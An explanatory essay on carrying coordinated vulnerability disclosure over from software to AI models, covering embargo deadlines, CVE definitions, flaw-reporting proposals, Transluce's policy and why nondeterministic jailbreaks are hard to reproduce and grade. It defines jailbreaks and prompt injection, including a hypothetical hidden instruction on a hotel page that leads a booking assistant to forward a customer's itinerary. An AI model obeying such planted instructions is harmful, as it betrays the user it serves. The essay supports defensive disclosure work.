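# Adapting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure from Software to AI Models

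## How coordinated disclosure works for software

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure is the usual procedure for handling a security flaw that an outsider finds in software. The finder privately tells the vendor, the company or group responsible for fixing the product. Everyone who knows of the flaw then keeps it secret for an agreed period, called the embargo, while the vendor works on a fix. After the embargo, the details become public. The main alternative is full disclosure, in which the finder publishes everything immediately without telling the vendor first.

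Security researchers and software companies developed coordinated disclosure for ordinary software after decades of dispute. People who find flaws in AI models now face the same questions about whom to tell and how long to wait before publishing. Whether the same answers work for AI models depends on what each step is for and what must be true of a flaw for that step to work.

*The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (Householder, Wassermann and colleagues, 2017) defines a vulnerability as a condition or behaviour that allows someone to violate an explicit or implicit security policy. It comes from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University that has handled vulnerability reports since 1988. The guide describes disclosure as a process in which each participant keeps asking what to do with the information and whom else to tell, until the answers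 are "nothing" and "no one".

### One bug, from discovery to advisory

WinRAR is a Windows program for packing and unpacking archive files. In 2025 a researcher who goes by whs3-detonator found a very ordinary security bug in how it handled the file paths stored inside archives. A malicious archive could make WinRAR put files in folders the user had not chosen, and an attacker could use this to run code with the user's privileges. The victim had to open a malicious file or visit a malicious page.

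CERT/CC's *Understanding CVD* names five roles in a case like this. The finder was whs3-detonator, and the vendor was RARLAB, which makes WinRAR. The coordinator was the Zero Day Initiative, a programme run by the security company Trend Micro that pays researchers for bugs and passes them on to vendors. It was also the reporter, the party that notifies the vendor. The deployers were the people and companies with WinRAR on their machines, who would have to install any fix RARLAB produced.

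Finders don't need a coordinator, and many don't use one. Householder and colleagues list reasons to involve one, including an inexperienced reporter, a dispute, or a flaw that affects several vendors. When CERT/CC coordinates a case, it contacts the vendor, helps develop and test patches where necessary, and helps notify other companies whose products contain the same code.

The WinRAR case moved quickly, taking two weeks from report to public advisory. RARLAB received the report on 5 June, according to the Zero Day Initiative's *RARLAB WinRAR Directory Traversal Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025). Help Net Security's *High-risk WinRAR RCE vulnerability patched, update quickly!* notes that RARLAB released a fix in a test version on 10 June. The Zero Day Initiative published its advisory, crediting the finder, on 19 June.

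In between, on 17 June, the bug received the number CVE-2025-6218. CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a public catalogue run by the American non-profit MITRE. The number lets a vendor, a journalist and a system administrator know they mean the same bug. MITRE's record of the same title (2025) gives the affected version (7.11), the type of mistake and a severity score of 7.8 out of 10. A later entry in the record shows that on 9 December 2025, six months after the fix came out, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the bug to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit. CERT/CC counts deployment as a separate phase after publication because a patch protects only those who install it.

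Little is public about what RARLAB did during those two weeks. *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) describes a vendor's work in detail, using the routine at curl, a free tool for transferring data over networks. Reports arrive through a private channel that only the reporter and the seven maintainers on the security team can see. The team first assesses the claims. If a report might have merit, the team asks follow-up questions and tests any code the reporter supplied. It rejects most reports at this stage because they identify no security problem. In 2025 the project was receiving three or four reports a week, but it had confirmed only about eighty vulnerabilities in roughly the previous five years.

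If a report holds up, the curl team and the reporter work out what triggers the bug and what it can lead to, agree on a severity from low to critical, and write a first patch. Checking and grading reports is called triage. Curl's code is public, so anyone can read a fix as soon as the team adds it. The maintainers add fixes for low- and medium-severity bugs early, without mentioning security, but hold fixes for serious bugs until about 48 hours before the release. About a week before publication, they also alert the people who maintain open-source operating systems so that those systems can have updates ready. On release day, the new version, the CVE entry, the original report and an advisory all become public. The advisory identifies the code changes that introduced and fixed the bug.

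### Why there is a deadline

These steps don't force a vendor to act quickly. RARLAB and the curl team chose to act promptly, but for a long time many vendors did not.

In the early years of computing, users and researchers who found a flaw usually reported it privately to the vendor, who was supposed to fix it, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier wrote in his newsletter, *Crypto-Gram* (2001). In practice, companies ignored the flaws or lied about them, he said in PCW's *Three Minutes With Security Expert Bruce Schneier*. Frustration with this led to the full-disclosure movement of the 1990s, whose adherents posted their findings in public, often to a mailing list called Bugtraq.

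Some of them wanted disclosure so that they could tell whether their own machines were vulnerable, a reason that had little to do with punishing vendors. In a 1994 post to the Bugtraq mailing list, an administrator who ran a lot of free software without vendor support explained that there was no other way to tell. The administrator was unconvinced that publicity produced better patches sooner, and asked for verifiable evidence.

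Schneier came to think that experience had settled the matter in favor of full disclosure. In a 2001 argument carried by the Information Security News mailing list, he credited it with turning an industry that belittled vulnerabilities into one that fixed them as fast as it could. In a 2007 essay calling full disclosure a "damned good idea", he wrote that secrecy rests on two assumptions, both of which he rejected: that hackers cannot find the flaws themselves, and that companies will spend money fixing flaws nobody else knows about.

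Twelve years after that post, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006) provided something closer to the evidence the administrator wanted. The study combined records from CERT/CC and the security site SecurityFocus. It estimated that disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to patch, and that instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. The data were observational. People choose which flaws to publish at once, and those flaws may differ from the rest in ways the records do not capture. Still, the result agrees with what practitioners had reported for years.

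By then CERT/CC had settled on a compromise. In a message to Bugtraq, CERT/CC (2000) announced that from 9 October it would disclose every vulnerability 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed. Government Technology reported that CERT/CC would still not publish exploits, meaning working code for attacking the flaw. The 45-day deadline still applies, but CERT/CC can shorten it when attackers are already using a flaw and extend it when the repair means changing a technical standard. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* acknowledges that a large organisation can find 45 days hard to meet, but says that researchers without a responsible route to publication often feel they can only get the vendor to act by publishing on their own. The deadline therefore restrains researchers as well as vendors, by giving researchers a reason to wait.

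Others adopted deadlines later, and their backlogs of unfixed vulnerabilities help explain why. According to CRN's *HP's Zero Day Initiative Gives Vendors Patching Deadline*, the Zero Day Initiative had around 120 reported vulnerabilities awaiting a fix, some three years old, when it introduced its first deadline of six months. It later cut the deadline from 180 days to 120, and says this helped reduce the time vendors took to fix vulnerabilities.

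The best-known deadline is the 90 days that Project Zero, a team of security researchers at Google, has given vendors since its launch in 2014, as XDA Developers noted. Before that, its researchers had let vendors choose the date for more than a decade. Many fixes took over six months, and some never came, as Project Zero (2019, since updated) explained. (Project Zero uses "coordinated vulnerability disclosure" only for that older arrangement, while CERT/CC uses it for private reporting with or without a fixed deadline.) By July 2025 the team had set a 90-day deadline for 2,131 vulnerabilities and had published only 95 of them without a patch, so vendors had met the deadline, counting short extensions, about 95.5% of the time. There is no control group, and vendors may prioritize Project Zero's reports over other people's, as the team acknowledges, but these limitations probably don't account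 for all of the improvement over the earlier decade.

Project Zero argues against waiting for slow vendors because attackers regularly find or buy the same bugs that researchers report. This is called rediscovery, and it means that attackers may already know about a flaw while it is under embargo. Delay would do little harm if only the finder and the vendor knew.

The remaining objection is that publishing an unpatched flaw helps attackers who didn't know about it. Project Zero replies that one of its reports usually describes only one of the several bugs an attacker needs, and that turning it into a real attack takes a lot more work. Anyone able to do that work could probably have found another bug instead. This argument is reasonable for the flaws Project Zero handles, but it depends entirely on that extra work being necessary, so it fails when the report is itself a usable attack.

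A vendor may also refuse to fix a bug because it considers the report invalid. Project Zero then publishes the details immediately, reasoning that nobody can object to public discussion of a bug that isn't a security problem.

### Why the details come out after the patch

A patch reveals much about the flaw it fixes, because attackers can study what changed and work backwards to the flaw. Defenders can seldom put the same effort into every update. If the vendor just urges everyone to update and says no more, as many vendors would prefer, it mostly keeps information from defenders.

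Willis (2021), writing for Project Zero, listed several uses for the details of a vulnerability: judging how urgent an update is, checking that the patch works, looking for variants of the same mistake, and writing signatures that detect attacks. Project Zero also wants other researchers to learn from each bug so that programmers can eliminate whole classes of mistakes instead of fixing them one at a time.

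Project Zero has changed its rule on when to publish more than once. Under the rule it tried in 2020, it published details on day 90, whether the vendor had shipped the patch on day 10 or day 89. This was meant to encourage vendors to finish early so that their users had time to update. They mostly did not, and they complained that details were appearing before most users had installed the fix. The 2021 rule, "90 + 30", therefore separated the time for patching from the time for updating. A vendor got 90 days to produce a patch. If it succeeded, Project Zero published the details 30 days after the patch, so a fix on day 40 meant publication on day 70. If it failed, Project Zero published everything on day 90, unless the vendor could promise a fix within another 14 days. For flaws that attackers were already exploiting, the vendor had seven days to produce a patch instead of 90.

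Willis acknowledged that the extra month would make defenders wait longer for the information he had just listed. He also expected to shorten both periods soon, perhaps to 84 and 28 days in 2022, but "90 + 30" lasted until November 2026. Silvanovich (2026) then announced shorter deadlines for Project Zero in *Policy and Disclosure*, because AI tools were finding and exploiting software bugs quickly. Anthropic, an AI company, also announced shorter deadlines for its own reports to vendors in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026).

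### Four things the procedure assumes

These policies differ on the number of days, but they rest on the same assumptions about what a flaw is like. These assumptions are seldom explicit because they are obvious for most software.

Coordinated disclosure for software starts with a discrete defect. WinRAR's bug was in how it handled file paths, and a curl advisory can point to the exact change that introduced a mistake. A finder can describe such a defect, a vendor can locate it, and catalogue maintainers can give it a number.

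Only RARLAB could repair WinRAR, so it was also clear who should receive the report. Responsibility for a software flaw is not always this clear. In July 2025, CERT/CC's *SMM callout vulnerabilities identified in Gigabyte UEFI firmware modules* (2025) described flaws in the start-up code of Gigabyte computers. AMI, which originally supplied the code, said it had already addressed them, but they reappeared in Gigabyte's version. Coordinators exist in large part because of cases like this.

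A patch is supposed to remove the defect, and the disclosure timetable depends on it. The embargo allows time to produce the patch, and the "30" in "90 + 30" allows time for people to install it. Patches are less reliable in practice than the policies suggest. Project Zero has seen first patches that were incomplete or that introduced a new vulnerability. Silvanovich concedes that whether a bug is fixed "has always been challenging and somewhat unresolved", especially for code that runs on the vendor's own computers, where outsiders cannot inspect it. Most AI models that people use run this way.

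Finally, the procedure relies on a demonstration that works every time. The curl team runs the code that a reporter supplies. If the bug appears, the report is sound, and if the same test no longer triggers it after the patch, the fix has probably worked. Some software bugs depend on timing and appear only occasionally, but programmers treat them as awkward exceptions.

Coordinated disclosure still works for software when one of these assumptions does not fully hold, because the other three usually do. With an AI model, all four can fail at once. Understanding why requires a rough knowledge of how the parts of such a system fit together.

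### The parts of an AI system

The model behind a chatbot is a very large collection of numbers called weights. When somebody types a question, a computer combines the words with the weights in a long series of calculations and produces an answer piece by piece, usually choosing each piece partly at random. The same question can therefore get different answers.

Developers produce a model's weights through training rather than writing them by hand. A computer works through vast amounts of text and other examples, adjusting the weights a little at a time so that the model's output moves closer to what the developer wants. Later rounds of training teach the model to follow instructions and to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with making weapons. These refusals come from the same weights as everything else the model does. The code around a model can have ordinary bugs, but no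 line of it contains the decision to refuse. To change that behaviour inside the model, a developer has to retrain it with new examples. Since the same weights serve many purposes, an adjustment made for one kind of request can alter the answers to others.

People rarely use a model on its own. Suppose a travel agency offers a booking assistant built on a model that it pays the developer to use. The agency begins every conversation with a system prompt, which customers normally do not see, instructing the model to discuss only travel and to keep other people's bookings private. It may add a guardrail, a separate filter that checks the model's inputs or outputs and blocks what it recognises as forbidden. It also builds an application around the model, with a chat window, access to the booking records and perhaps the ability to send email. The developer controls the weights, the agency controls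 the system prompt and the application, and either may run the guardrail.

Two kinds of attack on such systems are common. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce output its safeguards should block. The user is the attacker, and the input may be just a paragraph of ordinary prose. In a prompt injection, the user is usually the victim. The attacker hides instructions in something the model will read, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them against the user's wishes. For example, a hotel's web page might contain a hidden instruction to forward the customer's itinerary to a stranger. If a booking assistant reads the page and follows the instruction, the customer may never find out.

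Suppose a researcher finds a jailbreak that works on the booking assistant in four attempts out of ten. The researcher wants to report it responsibly, and either the developer or the agency could plausibly receive the report. The developer could retrain the model, or someone could tighten the guardrail to catch the researcher's exact wording, but a reworded attack might still work in one attempt out of ten. It is unclear whether this counts as a patch, or which day counts as the date of the fix.

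In 2017 Householder and colleagues at CERT/CC wrote that most vendors and researchers in traditional computing had "settled into a reasonable rhythm", and that the hard cases were internet-connected devices whose makers could not easily update them. CERT/CC's *Common Challenges in Vulnerability Analysis and Response* repeats that passage and extends the discussion to AI systems. These systems are often opaque even to the people who built them, and they can be hard to update when they depend on someone else's model. CERT/CC reports that conversations with the AI community are even more varied, and that it is not always clear what disclosure policy people there expect, "nor what 'fixing' a vulnerability might mean in that context."

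## What counts as a reportable flaw in a model

Before anyone fixes a reported problem or agrees to keep it secret, someone has to decide whether it is a flaw. This is usually quick for ordinary software. For example, RARLAB, which develops WinRAR, could easily see that an archive should not put files in folders the user hadn't chosen. It is harder to decide whether a chatbot's wrong or offensive answer is a flaw, because the developer never promised that every answer would be right.

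The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, define a vulnerability in two parts. The first is a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, which roughly means reading what should be private, altering what should not change, or putting a service out of action. The second is CERT/CC's test, the violation of a security policy. Only a semicolon joins the two parts, and a report may fit one but not the other.

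Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, argued that security definitions leave out much of what goes wrong with machine-learning models. They proposed the broader term "flaw" for any unexpected behaviour outside the "defined intent and scope" of a model's design, whether or not an attacker is involved. The definition in *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on flaw reporting, is closer to CERT/CC's. It keeps the idea of violating a policy, but the policy can concern safety or other undesirable effects as well as security.

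### Four cases

A jailbreak that gets a chatbot to give instructions for making a weapon fits the first half of the CVE definition badly, because the attacker has not read anybody's private data, altered a record or taken the service down. It fits CERT/CC's half if the developer's rules about forbidden topics count as a security policy, and CERT/CC seems to think they do. It used the phrase "jailbreak vulnerability" in its advisory *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025), and three months later it published *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025). For Cattell and colleagues, whether a jailbreak is a reportable flaw depends on what the developer said about the model, so a jailbreak violates nothing if the developer released the model as one with no protections.

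Suppose a company uses a classifier to sort job applications, and it rates women below equally qualified men. This may do a great deal of harm, but nobody has attacked anything, and the CVE Program tells the organisations that issue its numbers not to count behaviour without a security impact as a vulnerability. Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020) similarly left fairness out of *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* because people do not usually treat it as a security question. Under the broader definition, the bias is a flaw if the vendor described the classifier as unbiased. Cattell and colleagues had cases like this in mind, since many bias reports in the news fall outside the accepted meaning of a vulnerability.

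If a lawyer asks a chatbot for precedents and it cites a case that never existed, that is also not a vulnerability under either security definition. Whether it is a flaw in the broader sense depends on the product. A general chatbot whose developer warns that it makes things up has behaved as described, but a legal research tool sold on the promise of real citations has not, even if both use the same weights.

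When a chatbot reproduces private details from its training text, confidentiality has plainly suffered, but whether the model is at fault is disputed. *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*, by the chipmaker NVIDIA, argues that it is not, because memorising data is an inherent statistical property of models and the surrounding system should prevent leaks. Cattell and colleagues class one such attack on ChatGPT as a systematic error. They also note that the researchers who found it told OpenAI privately and waited 90 days before publishing, so in practice those researchers treated the leak as a vulnerability.

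### Why a model needs a stated purpose

Cattell and colleagues use a spam filter to explain why a mistake is not automatically a flaw. Everyone expects a filter to miss some spam, so a report of one missed email is of little use to the vendor, and even thousands may lead only to a routine update of the training data. A report is valuable if it describes an easy way to get past the filter. Some model outputs are also so unacceptable to the developer that a report of a single instance is valuable.

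The vendor therefore has to say what users should expect. In one example, the vendor of a malware detector states a false negative rate of 0.1 and a false positive rate of 0.001 for each large customer. The detector can miss one malicious file in ten and wrongly flag one harmless file in a thousand while still performing as described, so a single missed file is a mistake but not a flaw. To show a flaw, a finder would need enough files to demonstrate a higher miss rate than the vendor stated, or a way of disguising malware that reliably gets it past the detector.

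Spring and colleagues had reached much the same idea from the security side. They suggested that an acceptable error rate could serve as a model's security policy, which an attacker would violate by feeding the model inputs that are normally rare. They also warned that security analysts can find such statistical policies hard to reason about.

If a model has no stated purpose, its vendor can answer almost any complaint by saying that the model was never meant for that use, or that some mistakes are normal. Many developers publish a model card, which describes a model's intended uses and performance, but the cards vary a lot. Cattell and colleagues contrast Meta's extensive card for Llama 2 with the sparse one for an early model from the French company Mistral, which expected others to adapt the model and build it into larger systems. They considered Mistral's card too incomplete for judging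 flaw reports.

### Coordinated Flaw Disclosure, step by step

Their proposal, which they arranged to try out at the DEF CON hacker conference in 2024, makes the model card the standard for judging reports. The vendor first writes a longer card. Under "intent", the vendor gives a mission statement and as many precise performance measures as it can. An image generator's vendor might promise pictures that are safe for children and free of demographic bias. Under "scope", the vendor lists the system's limits, including known problems that it cannot or will not fix within a year. The card should cover the whole system, because a language model may produce hate speech that a separate filter then blocks.

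A finder who thinks the system has violated the card submits at least one input and the output that the system should not have produced. The finder also explains how the output contradicts the card and whether the error looks isolated or systematic.

The vendor first checks that the samples show what the finder describes, and can reject the report on technical grounds if they don't. It then decides whether the behaviour is within scope and contrary to the stated intent. Even if the samples support the report, the vendor can ask for more data or reject it on statistical grounds. Such a rejection may be fair, because someone could run an unbiased image generator a thousand times and submit only the twenty pictures that make it look biased.

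A vendor could also abuse statistical rejection, since outsiders can rarely check its claims about the system's overall performance. Cattell and colleagues therefore allow the finder to appeal any rejection to an independent panel. The panel can demand the vendor's data and examine it in private if it is too sensitive for the finder to see. If the data does not justify the rejection, the panel can recognise the flaw over the vendor's objection. Once a report succeeds, the samples stay on file for periodic retesting, because a flaw that disappears from one version of a model can return in the next.

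Vendors write their own model cards, which weakens the proposal. A company can put a serious problem out of scope by listing it as known and unresolved, or promise so little that few flaws would violate the card. A "common use" clause partly addresses this by bringing a use into scope when enough people rely on a general-purpose model for it, even if the developer did not plan for it. Invented citations could then become reportable in a chatbot that many lawyers use, even if its developer never offered it as a legal tool. The panel could also call for publication of a harmful flaw that remained out of scope. This gives finders much more than they have now, but only if vendors agree to take part. Cattell and colleagues also concede that model cards still lack a common standard.

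### CVE numbers for models

A CVE number can affect whether US government agencies must patch a flaw. Spring and colleagues observed that when government rules require agencies to patch all known vulnerabilities, people usually take "known" to mean listed in the National Vulnerability Database, which requires a CVE number for every entry. They used two thought experiments to explore what would happen if machine learning flaws also received CVE numbers.

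The first case concerned gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model's weights during training. CERT/CC had published a note warning that attackers can craft inputs that make classifiers trained this way give whatever wrong answer the attacker chooses. Spring and colleagues applied the 2020 CVE rules to the note line by line and concluded that it qualified for a CVE number. Because nobody knew a secure way to train a model with gradient descent, one number would cover every system that used it.

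Treating a flaw in gradient descent as a vulnerability was awkward. Nobody owns the method, so there was no obvious vendor to notify. The standard severity formula gave the maximum score of 10, because the worst case for such a widely used method includes crashing a self-driving car. Organisations that require prompt repair of everything with a CVE number would have had no patch to install. Several researchers and CERT/CC analysts therefore preferred to call the problem a "weakness". The Common Weakness Enumeration catalogues weaknesses, which are general types of mistake rather than vulnerabilities in particular products. It now has an entry for prompt injection (CWE, 2024).

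The second experiment assigned CVE numbers to individual trained models. Its example was a T-shirt whose pattern hid the wearer from two freely available programs for detecting people. A trained model at least has a version, and advice about it can be specific, such as switching to infrared cameras, which are harder to fool with a printed pattern. But Spring and colleagues believed that every trained model of the time was vulnerable to an attacker who understood its defences, so every released model would carry an open CVE number for an unknown length of time. They also worried that researchers would share fewer models if a CVE number seemed to reflect badly on them. They made no recommendation for or against.

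The CVE Program has since moved somewhat towards numbering AI flaws. Under its current rules, the organisations that issue numbers must not refuse to number a flaw solely because the product uses AI. They should issue numbers whether or not a fix exists, and lean towards issuing one when they cannot decide. As in 2020, a technology that nobody can use securely gets a single number. But under another rule, bypassing an "inherently imperfect" detection technique should not count as a vulnerability unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or has a specific vulnerability. Many jailbreaks fit that description fairly well, although one could argue that a guardrail that fails against simple rewording is fundamentally ineffective.

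More specific guidance has been slow to arrive. A CVE Board member warned that outside organisations might decide what CVE numbers cover in AI if the programme did not (CVE Board, 2024). By October 2025, a working group had presented the board with a draft playbook, which emphasised that most problems arise in applications of models, not in the models themselves (CVE Board, 2025). According to *No CVE, No Problem*, by the security company Zafran, the group's early view was that a prompt injection that only bypasses detection should generally get no number, while one that exposes personal data could. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* is a separate effort for AI companies that use their models to discover vulnerabilities.

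NVIDIA argues that a model should almost never get a CVE number. It says these numbers exist to track "discrete, fixable weaknesses", whereas jailbreaks and the extraction of memorised data exploit normal model behaviour. It compares a model to a database that an attacker reaches through a badly written application, where the database works as designed and the fault is in the application. It allows one possible exception, for a model that someone deliberately sabotaged during training, because the sabotage is in an identifiable set of weights.

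NVIDIA is right that a CVE number helps nobody if it only repeats that all models are open to a type of attack. Its database comparison is less convincing, because programmers know how to stop an application from passing an attacker's commands to a database, but nobody has an equally dependable way to recognise every jailbreak. NVIDIA also relies on the confidentiality, integrity and availability part of the CVE definition, but the current definition includes violations of a security policy too.

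The organisations that issue CVE numbers are making their own decisions about what counts as a flaw. Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, assigned CVE-2026-4399 to a way for users to evade the restrictions on a chatbot called Millie. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in 1millionbot Millie chatbot* rates the severity at 8.7 out of 10, with a high impact on confidentiality and none on integrity or availability. The vendor fixed the problem in version 3.6.0. Millie is an application with version numbers and an identifiable vendor, so it fits the CVE system much more easily than a model on its own would.

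### Transluce's two categories

Transluce, a non-profit that tests AI systems, regularly has to decide whether to warn a developer before publishing what it finds. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, dated 27 August 2026, distinguishes security vulnerabilities from behavioural flaws.

To count as a security vulnerability, a problem must be reproducible, clearly defined and widely agreed to be undesirable. It must also be able to cause concrete harm in the near term by giving malicious people meaningful help, and it must have a specific, feasible technical fix. Traditional security bugs generally qualify. So does a "small minority" of weaknesses in a model's safeguards, such as universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of harmful requests, and weaknesses tied to cyberattacks or biological weapons.

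For these vulnerabilities, Transluce generally tells the developer first and publishes within 60 days. It will wait longer only if both sides agree and the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix the problem. If other systems may share the vulnerability, Transluce may tell their developers too.

Most of what Transluce finds in models' behaviour and safeguards belongs in the other category. Its examples of behavioural flaws include flattery of users, deception, hate speech and the sexual grooming of minors, so flaws in this category can be serious. Transluce decides case by case whether to publish and whether to warn the developer first. It considers whether a feasible fix exists or the problem is scientifically unsolved, whether the developer is likely to act during the waiting period, and whether secrecy would protect the public. Publishing may help people choose a safer product without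 helping attackers much.

Several exceptions apply to both categories. Transluce may withhold details that would do more harm than good, especially about models with public weights, since nobody can patch copies that people have already downloaded. It may hold back some of its test attacks to check later whether a fix works beyond the examples it shared. It may give no advance warning to a developer that retaliates against researchers or has no reasonable disclosure policy protecting them. Confidentiality agreements can prevent Transluce from following its usual practice, though it promises to respect the policy's spirit within them. It may also remove sensitive personal information.

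### Whether a flaw has to be fixable

Transluce sensibly asks whether a flaw can be fixed, because an embargo on an unfixable flaw mostly keeps users ignorant of a risk. This reasoning seems right for many behavioural flaws. Newspaper coverage of a chatbot that encourages delusions will probably not make it more dangerous, and may lead some users to stop relying on it.

Whether universal jailbreaks fit this scheme depends on what counts as a fix, which the definition leaves open. Transluce lists them as security vulnerabilities, which implies that it believes a specific fix generally exists for them. One usually does if blocking the reported wording is enough. But if a fix must also stop the same trick in other wordings, there may not be one, and the jailbreak would then not meet Transluce's definition.

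The finder is also poorly placed to judge whether a fix is feasible, because developers know far more than outsiders about what they can retrain or filter. Yet under this scheme Transluce has to make that judgment before deciding whether to contact them. A developer's incentives depend on whose definition applies. Calling a problem an inherent property of models keeps it out of the CVE catalogue under NVIDIA's approach, but under Transluce's it could mean that the developer is not warned about the problem.

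A flaw can be both dangerous and unfixable, as with a serious jailbreak of a model whose weights anyone can download. Such a flaw would not meet Transluce's definition of a security vulnerability, yet publishing its details could do more damage than publishing those of most flaws that do. Transluce can still withhold the details under its exception for harmful information, though one would expect the definition itself to cover such a flaw.

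The CVE Program's approach seems better on this point, because the program decides whether something is a vulnerability without asking whether anyone can repair it. (It does give separate CVE numbers to problems that need separate repairs.) People could then consider the prospects of a repair when deciding how long to wait before disclosure. A finder might still misjudge how long the developer needs, but could at least ask the developer first.

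## Proving a flaw that appears only some of the time

Even after a vendor agrees that an output would break its rules, the finder has to show that the model produces it. For an ordinary bug, the curl team runs the reporter's code and sees whether the bug appears. A vendor who tests a jailbreak this way may get five refusals in a row and close the report, even though the finder got the forbidden answer twice that morning. They can both have tested correctly, because a model can respond differently to the same prompt.

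### Why the same prompt gets different answers

The software picks each token, a word or piece of a word, at random according to probabilities that the model calculates. A setting called temperature controls how spread out those probabilities are. Higher temperatures make unlikely tokens more common, and at zero the software always picks the most probable token. Each token affects those after it, so one unusual pick near the start of a reply can turn a refusal into an answer.

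*The Instability of Safety* (2025) shows roughly how large this effect is in Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. A safety verdict from a single run matched the verdict from five runs 98.7% of the time at temperature 0, but only 90.3% at temperature 1. These figures probably overstate the reliability of a single run, since that run was one of the five.

Setting the temperature to zero doesn't guarantee identical answers, and chat products often don't let users do it. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that such small differences can change a model's reply, using two runs of the same question at temperature zero. In one run, "know" was the most likely next word at 49.75%, with "have" at 43.91%. In the other, "have" led by 46.65%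 to 46.64%, and the two replies diverged from that word on. The paper reports tests of four openly available models on twelve combinations of hardware and batch size. One model's accuracy on a set of competition maths problems varied with a standard deviation of about nine percentage points. The variation disappeared when the computer kept more digits in its calculations.

A hosted model can give different replies to the same prompt even at temperature zero. Writing on *Connectionism*, the research blog of the AI company Thinking Machines, Horace He (2025) attributes this mainly to changing load, in a passage highlighted by Willison (2025). Load affects batch size, which is the number of requests a server processes together, so a finder's result can depend on how many other people are using the service. According to slides from UNC Charlotte, a thousand runs of one prompt at temperature zero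 gave 80 different replies. All thousand matched once the engineers made the calculation independent of batch size.

*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) adds chip models, driver versions and library updates to the causes. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) points out that rounding shifts the probabilities themselves, which can matter at higher temperatures too. Random sampling will still account for most of the variation a finder sees in a chatbot. Rounding matters mainly because it prevents a finder from avoiding the problem by asking for an exact replay.

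The model may also have changed between the finder's test and the vendor's. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that offer models through an API, the interface that lets other programs use a model. All nine give their models dated or numbered names, but several also offer a shorter name that points to whatever version is current. One such name, deepseek-chat, pointed to ten documented releases in turn over nineteen months. None of the nine companies gives outsiders a way to check that the model answering them is the one its safety documents describe.

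To detect such changes, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the single letter "x" every hour to 189 API endpoints, each serving one model, and compared the probabilities returned. They found 37 likely changes in just over four months. Their method can't distinguish a retrained model from new server software, but either could alter how often a jailbreak works. They also describe three incidents in 2025 when the chatbot Grok ran on the social network X with an altered system prompt. Its developer, xAI, blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

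Researchers have trouble repeating even published work on hosted models. In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce 18 studies that had used OpenAI's models. They could run only five and fully reproduced none.

Two people can also get different behaviour at the same moment. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) mentions routing errors that affected up to 16% of requests. A chatbot's responses may depend on a user's saved instructions, earlier conversations or subscription, and a company may be testing a new filter on some accounts. Abraham and Bucknall found that none of the seven companies with both a chatbot and an API discloses which dated version the chatbot runs. Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter to OpenAI's models by default, but OpenAI's own API does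 not. An engineer who checks a chatbot jailbreak through the API may therefore be testing a different system.

### Graders that disagree

A finder who repeats a prompt hundreds of times will probably ask another language model to grade the replies, and the result depends heavily on the grader. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), researchers repeated harmful requests without changing a word. The success rate was 100% when they only looked for refusal phrases, 50% when a language model graded the content, and 42% when they read the replies informally themselves.

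*MultiBreak* (2026) reports that two recent grading models gave success rates about 30% apart for the same system. Grading accuracy also varies with the kind of harm. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), language models were fairly good at recognising violent content but poor at recognising unsafe financial advice.

Graders can still agree about which models are worse. In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026), two graders ranked 79 models in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.87, although one of them counted more successes. This agreement helps anyone comparing models, but a vendor who wants to know whether a flaw has become rare needs the actual rate.

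Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give a formula for the error that a grader introduces. If the true success rate is a, the measured rate will on average be

TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

where TPR is the share of real successes that the grader recognises, and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. In their example, two systems each give harmful answers half of the time, and the grader is right about 80% of the replies from each. The measured rates are nevertheless 60% and 46%, because the grader makes more false alarms on one system and misses more real successes on the other.

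For a rare flaw, false alarms can outnumber real cases. Suppose a flaw appears in 2% of replies, and the grader catches 90% of the real cases but wrongly flags 5% of the harmless replies. It will flag about 6.7% of all replies, and nearly three quarters of those will be harmless. If the vendor then removes the flaw completely, the measured rate will fall only to 5%. Someone should therefore read every flagged reply before reporting a small percentage.

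### The arithmetic of repeated tries

Suppose a prompt triggers a flaw with probability p on each independent try. The chance of seeing the flaw at least once in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If the flaw appears 2% of the time, a finder who tries 100 times has a 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%, chance of seeing it, while a vendor who tries ten times has about an 82% chance of seeing nothing. A vendor's reply of "could not reproduce" therefore means very little unless it includes the number of tries.

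By the same formula, repeated tries can easily inflate a success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a published comparison in which a new jailbreak method scored 89% and an older one 31%. The older method was scored on one reply per request, while the newer one was scored on the best of 392. A prompt that works only 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

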